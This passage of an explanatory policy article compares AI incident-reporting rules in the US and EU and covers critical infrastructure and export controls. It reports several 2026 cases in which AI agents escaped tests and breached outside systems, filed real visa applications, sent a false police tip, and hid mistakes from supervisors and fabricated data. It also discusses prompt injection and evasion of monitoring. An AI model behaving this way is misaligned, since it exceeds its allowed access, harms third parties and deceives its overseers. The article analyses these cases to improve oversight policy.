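# AI incident reporting and critical infrastructure protection in national AI security policy

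## The three policy instruments and who runs them

National AI security policy deals with the dangers AI systems pose to a country's safety and to the services its people depend on. It has three main instruments. Incident reporting requires or encourages companies to tell the government when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. Critical infrastructure protection keeps water, power, hospitals and similar services running through attacks and breakdowns. Export controls require a licence before certain chips, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Governments used all three long before large language models existed, for aviation safety, power grids and the Cold War trade in electronics, and gradually extended them to AI.

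### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaches a safeguard. This broad term covers events such as a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, a criminal using a model to write malware, and an agent leaving its test environment. A near miss is an event that causes no incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

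In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined a narrower class of event. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. The agencies call the event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so break the rules, controls or security measures that their operator had used to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The rules may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects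 nobody outside the company.

The agencies treat an agent's action as instructed, rather than "uninstructed", when an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, which is called prompt injection, they therefore do not regard the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model in which someone deliberately planted a backdoor. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary unprompted can make similar headlines while being very different events. An investigator may need weeks of log analysis to tell them apart, which makes it hard to classify the incident in a report due in the first days.

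The agencies kept the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. A control incident is therefore defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or the information on it.

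AI companies' systems can be both the source and the target of a single incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

The visa case that Anthropic disclosed in October is an example of a control incident that is not also a cybersecurity incident. According to Hoefer, a model under test was asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Nobody broke into anything, and the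 agencies' list of control incidents outside the cyber domain includes unauthorised interactions with external parties, along with unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical equipment. The case could arguably count as a cybersecurity incident too, since the federal definition covers breaches of acceptable use policies, and a website's owner might consider bogus applications such a breach.

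A cybersecurity incident can also happen without a control incident. For example, when a criminal directs a model to break into a hospital's records, the model is doing what its operator told it to do.

These distinctions determine who is told about an event. Most US disclosure duties arise when a target is damaged or someone suffers a concrete loss. According to Merken and Scarcella, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. Healthcare and finance have their own federal rules. A company that sees alarming AI behaviour in testing, with no leak and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

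### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition depends on the consequences of a loss, regardless of who owns the asset, so a private pipeline can qualify. It is hard to apply to a small plant whose failure would be a disaster for a town but have no noticeable national effect. In practice, federal policy works by sector. A 2013 presidential directive sorted the country's infrastructure into sixteen sectors and gave each a lead agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Department of Energy for electricity, oil and gas.

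Unlike ordinary businesses, operators in many of these sectors rely on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In a water treatment plant, for example, sensors measure the flow, the tank levels and the chlorine in the water. Small industrial computers read the sensors many times a minute and respond by starting a pump, opening a valve or changing the dose of a chemical. Staff watch the process from a control room and can override the computers. The utility also has ordinary information technology, an office network for billing, email and payroll. An office network failure delays the bills, but if the control system fails or someone feeds it false readings, the town may lose water pressure or receive water with the wrong dose of chlorine.

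A utility may also keep an OT controller in service for twenty years, and installing a security update can mean stopping the process it runs. Many of these devices date from a time when engineers assumed nobody outside the plant could reach them.

### How an export control works

US export controls start from a Commerce Department list of goods, software and technology, which describes each item by technical features such as a chip's processing performance. The exporter looks up the item and then the destination, since the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. The buyer's identity or the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement for an item that would otherwise ship without one. If a licence is required, the company applies to the department, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully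 ships without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal, and the department can bar the offender from exporting. The rules for AI chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have changed repeatedly.

### Who does what in the United States

No single US agency runs AI security. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps infrastructure operators defend theirs. It can issue binding orders to those agencies, but it works with private operators mostly through warnings, advice and free services. If a sector has binding security rules, they usually come from its own regulator.

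NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and has no police function. Its AI centre, which assesses the safety of new models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre's position is unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited months earlier to co-manage the centre. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the centre as a tiny division that had no permanent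 leader and had stopped publishing its research. Reporting to the White House could compromise the impartial testing that gives the centre its value, although neither story shows that anyone altered a test result.

The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, secures the government's classified and military systems. Its Super Intelligence Security Center was one of the three bodies that wrote the October practices. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) a joint 60-day task on the secure deployment of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The order is also the basis for voluntary testing before release, which the NSA and CAISSI carry out, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident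 Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent.

Events in early December 2026 tested this division of work. AI companies had privately told the government of weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the response. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to newer algorithms, and the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement that there was no immediate, widespread threat. NIST, which owns the civilian standards that most of the economy relies on, posted one short statement late the next day, with no technical detail. Soghoian, though a critic of the NSA, found that the NSA had been the most useful source of technical information. Although the agencies' roles were clear on paper, a bank or water utility that looked to NIST for guidance got the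 least.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, handles export licences. It maintains the control list, decides on applications together with other departments, and investigates violations.

States have become the main source of binding duties on AI developers. California requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and similar requirements take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. States can also sue developers. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), a news digest that draws on the Guardian, reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The nearest federal equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue a company for deceiving consumers about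 the safety of its product.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A White House task force sits above these agencies but has no legal power over them. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later he announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal effort. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

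Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Force had no statutory authority, budget or place in the structure of government at its launch.

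The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle the technology, which closes on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. Michael took on designing a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

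That same week the leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The Force cannot fine companies or compel them to produce documents, but its leaders can through the offices they already hold. Ferguson's FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, over agents that escaped their test environments. A company that reports an escape to the Force is therefore reporting to a body that Ferguson helps lead while his agency investigates such escapes. According to Emergent, the Force advised agencies in November to limit the liability of companies that come forward.

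On 12 November, the Task Force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. This was the first time it had looked beyond AI developers in any detail. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that on 3 December the Task Force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four central goals of the accord and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord remains nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

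### Why join the three

The argument for treating reporting, protection and export controls as one policy is that each leaves a gap which another can partly fill. Reports show what fails, but they arrive after the event and do not repair the damage. Protection limits the damage, but defenders with little money need to know which failures to prepare for, and reports are the best evidence of that. Export controls limit who holds the capability, but they work slowly and do not stop every transfer, so operators still have to prepare for attackers who have obtained the technology. Licensing officials could in turn use reports of what models actually did to decide which capabilities to control.

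The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency planning, similarly warns that "reporting is not response". It says that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The group promotes chip tracking, so it has a stake in the second point. The first is harder to dismiss, because a report of a grave incident is of limited use if the government has not decided who will act on it.

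There are also reasons to keep the instruments separate. A company will probably write a less candid report if it expects the officials who license its exports to read it. The instruments also work at different speeds: a report takes hours or days, while a change in export rules takes months or years. And if an agency shares details of a weakness widely enough to help every water utility, attackers will get them too.

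Most countries have not chosen to join the three instruments. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels, while national authorities supervise infrastructure operators and grant export licences under separate EU laws. Britain divides the work among its AI Security Institute, its National Cyber Security Centre and an export licensing unit. In the United States, BIS and NIST's AI centre are both part of the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act does not require the officials who write the control list to consider AI incident reports.

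## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting threshold is the harm or risk an event must reach before the law requires a report. If lawmakers set it too low, the agency gets more reports of odd model behaviour than it can read, but if they set it too high, the government hears about a failing safeguard only after somebody gets hurt. US states have set high thresholds. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in late November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met them. By then, agents built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all got into outside organisations' systems.

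### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers four kinds of event:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
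- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

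The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from software combinations in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion, according to a committee analysis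 by the California State Assembly.

Deception is therefore the only category that a company can meet when nobody has suffered any harm.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories and figures, almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), part of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The three laws differ mainly in who receives the report and how quickly it must be filed.

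Lawmakers in both California and New York first considered wider definitions. In California, an amendment added the condition that weight theft or loss of control must cause death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide to the bill. New York's legislature passed a wider text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which defined "critical harm" as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Even if no such harm had occurred, a company had to report four kinds of event whenever they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft, escape or accidental release of weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model.

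That text never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that kept several of New York's provisions and took much of the rest from California. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first version and replaced it with the current article.

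### The European definitions

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, point 49, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
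- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU threshold, a single death must be reported, and so must a rights violation that causes no physical harm. In that respect the threshold is far lower than the American one, but both apply only after harm has happened.

The EU AI Act uses this definition in two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of this duty as early warning of harmful patterns. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is the relevant duty for frontier companies. These developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting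 under the EU AI Act*.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the Article 55 duty. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it must report more than the harms in Article 3. They must also report any "serious cybersecurity breach" involving their model, even if nobody is injured. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out of secure storage. Signatories must report an event even if they only suspect, "with reasonable likelihood", that their model caused it.

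### What happened in 2026

The argument over which events must be reported began after two of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face contacted it.

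An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google publicly confirmed this almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

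Anthropic's cases were stranger and, from what is known, less intrusive. One involved the visa applications described earlier, and in the other a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer.

None of these sources reports a death or injury in any of the five events. The table applies the definitions to these events and to a hypothetical case in which a thief copies a frontier model's weights and no injury follows. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so the entries for those states show what the wording would have required. A regulator with access to the companies' logs might reach different answers for some entries.

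| Event | California, New York, Illinois | AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice | New York's bill as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, unless the deception category applies | Disputed | Yes, if the breach was "serious" | Probably |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | No, unless the deception category applies | Doubtful: no known harm of a listed kind | Yes, if the breach was "serious" | Probably |
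| Gemini and three companies | No, unless the deception category applies | Doubtful: no known harm of a listed kind | Yes, if the breaches were "serious" | Probably |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | No | No | Probably not: the department reported no compromise | Arguable |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | No | Doubtful: would need a rights violation or other listed harm | Probably not | Arguable |
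| Theft of weights, nobody injured | No | Doubtful: would need "serious harm to property" | Yes, named expressly | Yes, if the theft showed a higher risk of critical harm |

The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident, described earlier, fits all five real events better than any of these laws does, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on the damage. It would miss the theft, because there a person acts and the AI system is the target.

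The state laws are hardest to defend in the case of the theft. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Yet a California developer that discovers the theft has no duty to report it until somebody is hurt, and by then it may be impossible to trace the injury to the stolen copy. There may be one way around this if the model copied itself out and the loss exceeded $1 billion. California and New York count intangible property as property, so a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had come true. The argument does not work when a person steals the weights, because the model itself must be doing one of the three listed things.

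### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The agents in the breach got past OpenAI's controls, which most people would call a loss of control, but the law counts this only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as dangerous conduct, but the breach was too small for the catastrophe category because it did not injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

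Deception is the closest fit, and it is the category where the officials' view is most open to challenge. A model can evade a control without deceiving anyone. To meet the definition, the agents would have had to mislead OpenAI to defeat its controls or monitoring, and to do so in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this one tested cybersecurity skills. But the company is the first to judge whether a breakout shows a "materially increased" risk of mass casualties, which is a matter of opinion.

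Whether incidents like those OpenAI later disclosed must be reported depends on this judgement. In September the company voluntarily described six further incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. According to Wheatley, its agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. An agent that hides its mistakes is plainly deceiving its developer, but a company could still conclude in good faith that a concealed error in a routine task is little evidence of a risk of 50 deaths and so falls outside the statute.

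### Why lawyers disagree about EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which then asked for more information. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it arguably caused none of the harms in Article 3. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

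Part of the disagreement is about what counts as serious harm. A company whose servers are compromised has to investigate and rebuild them, which might qualify as serious harm to property, but the Act does not explain how severe the harm must be. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted "broad industry criticism" of the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to build a reporting process around them.

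Developers could also dispute whether the Code requires them to report cybersecurity breaches that cause none of the harms listed in the Act. The Commission's position is that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind a court. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3, including "serious incident". A developer could therefore argue that the Code sets a timetable for reporting breaches that cause one of the Act's harms, and creates no duty to report other breaches. The counterargument is that the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from death, property damage and the other harms, which would be pointless if a breach had to cause one of those harms to count.

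The objection with the widest consequences concerns unreleased models. Article 3(63) excludes AI models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. If the models that attacked Hugging Face fell under this exclusion, OpenAI had no Article 55 duty for them, however much damage they did. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view", 2026) calls this a structural gap because lawmakers wrote the Act with finished products in mind.

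The Code supports a broader reading. Signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code treats the different versions of a model together, including versions with few or no safeguards. On this reading, an internal test version of a model already on sale is covered. It is harder to argue that an entirely new, unreleased model is covered.

This uncertainty affects what companies file. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but sent no formal report about another security incident, "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The office knew about the second incident and was in contact with the company. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office also sent Anthropic questions about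 a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The answers may settle how the office interprets the law, but only a court can decide whether that interpretation is correct.

### Harm, or the risk of harm

A threshold based on harm is easy to apply because a company, a regulator and a judge will mostly agree on whether an injury has happened. But most of what a government wants to learn from AI incidents comes before the harm. The Hugging Face breach showed that a leading developer's agents could get out of a test and into another company's servers without the developer noticing. A breach of servers that controlled a hospital's power supply would have shown the same thing, but it could also have harmed patients.

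Risk-based thresholds cover these events but require somebody to estimate a probability. Under California's deception category, a developer must link one model's behaviour to the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. New York's first bill had the same difficulty, although it at least named observable events, such as stolen weights or a failed control, before addressing risk.

Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) starts from national security instead of a casualty count. Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, and includes frontier AI development alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and life-science research that could be misused. The US government already runs incident regimes for those other sectors, and Ortega models each part of the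 AI regime on them. A provider would have to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, and notify a government agency of incidents after deployment. The agency would then help amend the provider's safety and security procedures.

One advantage is that a case written before release would give the agency a record of what the provider believed about its system, which it could compare with later events. The comparison with nuclear power also makes a mandatory regime look less unusual than AI companies tend to suggest. But Ortega designed the regime for systems already deployed. The Hugging Face breach and the Gemini hacks both happened in testing, so a legislature that adopted the proposal today would need to extend it to testing to cover them.

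### Near misses

GovAI's first recommendation is to make developers report near misses as well as incidents. The argument, which Hoefer also makes, comes from older safety fields. A collection of near misses can reveal more than the single failure behind an accident, including which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failure in time, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Serious accidents are also rare, so an agency that studies only accidents will learn slowly.

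No law described here requires a developer to file a report for a near miss alone. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Under the Code, companies include near-miss data only as supporting material, when they report a serious incident and find a connected pattern. The US agencies' October practices create a voluntary channel for reporting near misses.

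A near-miss rule is difficult to write because the meaning of "near miss" depends on where the main reporting threshold is. Under California's law, an "incident" involving loss of control requires an injury, so the Hugging Face breach would be at most a near miss. Under the federal practices, the breach was a full incident, and a near miss would be something smaller, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Adding "and near misses" to California's definition would therefore cover the Hugging Face breach, but adding it to the federal definition would cover every blocked attempt in every test, including the many that developers deliberately produce when they test their agents properly.

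A workable rule could exempt attempts that a safeguard stopped as intended, and require a report when the last safeguard failed or when luck prevented the harm. The visa applications would have to be reported under this rule because nothing on Anthropic's side prevented the model from submitting them, even though the State Department did not process them. A periodic count of blocked attempts would probably be enough to show whether they were becoming more common.

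### Training, testing and internal use

Companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before selling them, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. A law that applies only after release misses incidents in this period. GovAI therefore recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

On paper, California's law already covers internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a company filing a report must state whether the event involved internal use. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The 2026 test incidents fall outside the law because of its injury requirement. The EU sets a lower bar for harm, but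 it is unclear whether its reporting duty covers unreleased models.

The commercial objection is that companies need room to test dangerous behaviour, and that a duty to report everything an agent does in a test would discourage hard tests. This objection is fair for events that stay inside the test environment, but much weaker once an agent has reached a third party. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the State Department had not agreed to take part in a test, and it made no difference to them whether the model was already on sale.

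### Which developers must report

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its top tier starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

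In New York, a developer's size also affects enforcement. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but only when a large frontier developer fails to report, according to a summary by IRMI, an insurance and risk-management publisher. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no equivalent fine. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a company can tell before training starts whether the law will apply, and outsiders can check this more easily than they could under most alternatives. California's legislature also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model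 and frontier developer each year, starting by January 2027. The statute does not require the same for the definition of a critical safety incident, where the 2026 events exposed the gap.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that an agent's risk should be judged by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it operates, rather than by computing power. Much of the danger, they argue, comes from what an agent can reach and how freely it can act. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A small firm that builds an agent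 on someone else's model has no reporting duty under the state laws, because it has not trained a frontier model.

The original developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot see what people do with their copies, so it has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang would spread the reporting duty along the supply chain, which could include companies that host such models and companies that build products on them. New York's first bill took a similar step by covering smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The current definition has no such clause.

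Their criteria would fit the risk better than a single number does, but they would be harder to apply. An agent's autonomy changes whenever its owner gives it a new tool or permission, so a company could meet the criteria without noticing. A more practical first step would be to keep the computing test for duties that require preparation, such as safety frameworks, and to require a report from anyone whose agent causes a listed event. A small firm would then have no compliance costs until its agent caused such an event.

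Reports from outsiders can fill some of the gap in the meantime. California's reporting form is open to the public, although the state is required to review only developers' reports. Under the EU Code, signatories search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government testers, not through mandatory reports.

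### The case for narrow thresholds

When a company reports an incident, engineers have to reconstruct what happened, lawyers have to review the account, and executives worry about who else will read it. A large company has the staff for this, but at a start-up it may take up the time of the only people who could fix the fault. If the reporting threshold is vague as well as low, companies will report anything doubtful to protect themselves, and the serious cases will be harder to find.

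The agencies that receive the reports are also a weak point. California's Office of Emergency Services has to deal with fires and earthquakes as well, and the federal AI testing centre is tiny. An agency that receives a report and does nothing may be worse off than one that never received it, because it can no longer say it did not know. Under a narrow rule, a small staff can at least concentrate on the worst events. Companies can also be certain about what they must report, which matters when failing to report can lead to a fine of $1 million.

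These are good arguments against requiring a full report on every strange output, but they do not justify a threshold so high that no event clearly met it in a year of breakouts. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only what the law requires, the first summary may contain almost nothing, despite covering a year when agents broke into several organisations. An agency cannot learn from incidents that go unreported, and receiving few reports does not mean it is receiving the right ones.

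The number of reports would also probably be manageable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI lists 80 loss-of-control incidents. That is probably an undercount for the industry, but a state office could read 80 short notices and require detailed reports only for the few most serious incidents. The EU Code already bases the detail a signatory must give on the severity of the incident.

The best trigger for a report would be a short list of facts that a company can establish within about a day, without having to forecast mass casualties. The list might include an agent gaining access to a third party's system without permission, weights leaving secure storage, an agent disabling or deceiving its monitoring, and an uninstructed action that reaches a public authority or an infrastructure operator. All five of the 2026 events would qualify. Strange behavior by an agent inside a sealed test would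 not, unless the agent had interfered with the monitoring.

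## Detecting an incident and filing the report

A reporting duty has no effect until somebody notices the event, and in 2026 the company responsible was often not the first to notice. OpenAI heard of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, and Anthropic did not find July's false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

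The October practices by NIST, NSA and CISA are the most detailed federal advice on closing this gap. They follow an incident through five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical limits on what agents can do; 2. Staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watching for unexpected behaviour; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Gathering, keeping and studying the evidence; 6. Limiting the damage and stopping the agent |
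| Recover | 7. Checking and improving containment before any restart |
| Report | 8. Working with those affected; 9. Telling the government; 10. Informing the public |

### Preparing to notice

What a company can prove after an incident depends largely on what it set up before the agent started. The agencies want each agent to have written instructions stating the scope and limits of its task. A control incident is by definition an action that nobody instructed, so an investigator can hardly show that an agent went outside its task if nobody recorded the task.

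Other preparations both limit the agent and produce evidence. Routing every network connection through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses stops most stray connections and records the attempts. The agencies also tell companies to map the places where an agent could leave something behind for later or communicate unseen, especially ways of copying model weights or running a model without monitoring. Companies should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

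Second, companies should prepare their staff by running drills, working with outside auditors, and agreeing in advance on how to score the severity of incidents and near misses. The agencies suggest that severity depends on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they leave the scoring scale to future work. For now each company can devise its own, so two companies may rate the same incident differently. It would help to record the two factors separately. If an agent got into a hospital's network but happened to affect nothing, it would score high on conduct and low on impact, and a single averaged score would hide the conduct, which is the more worrying factor.

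Companies should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face had the staff and contacts to reach OpenAI, but a small town's water department might not know whom to call, or even which company's agent it had seen. The channel needs a published address and someone on duty who can match an outsider's timestamp and network address to the company's own records, so an ordinary customer-support queue is probably not enough.

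### Monitoring the agents and checking the monitors

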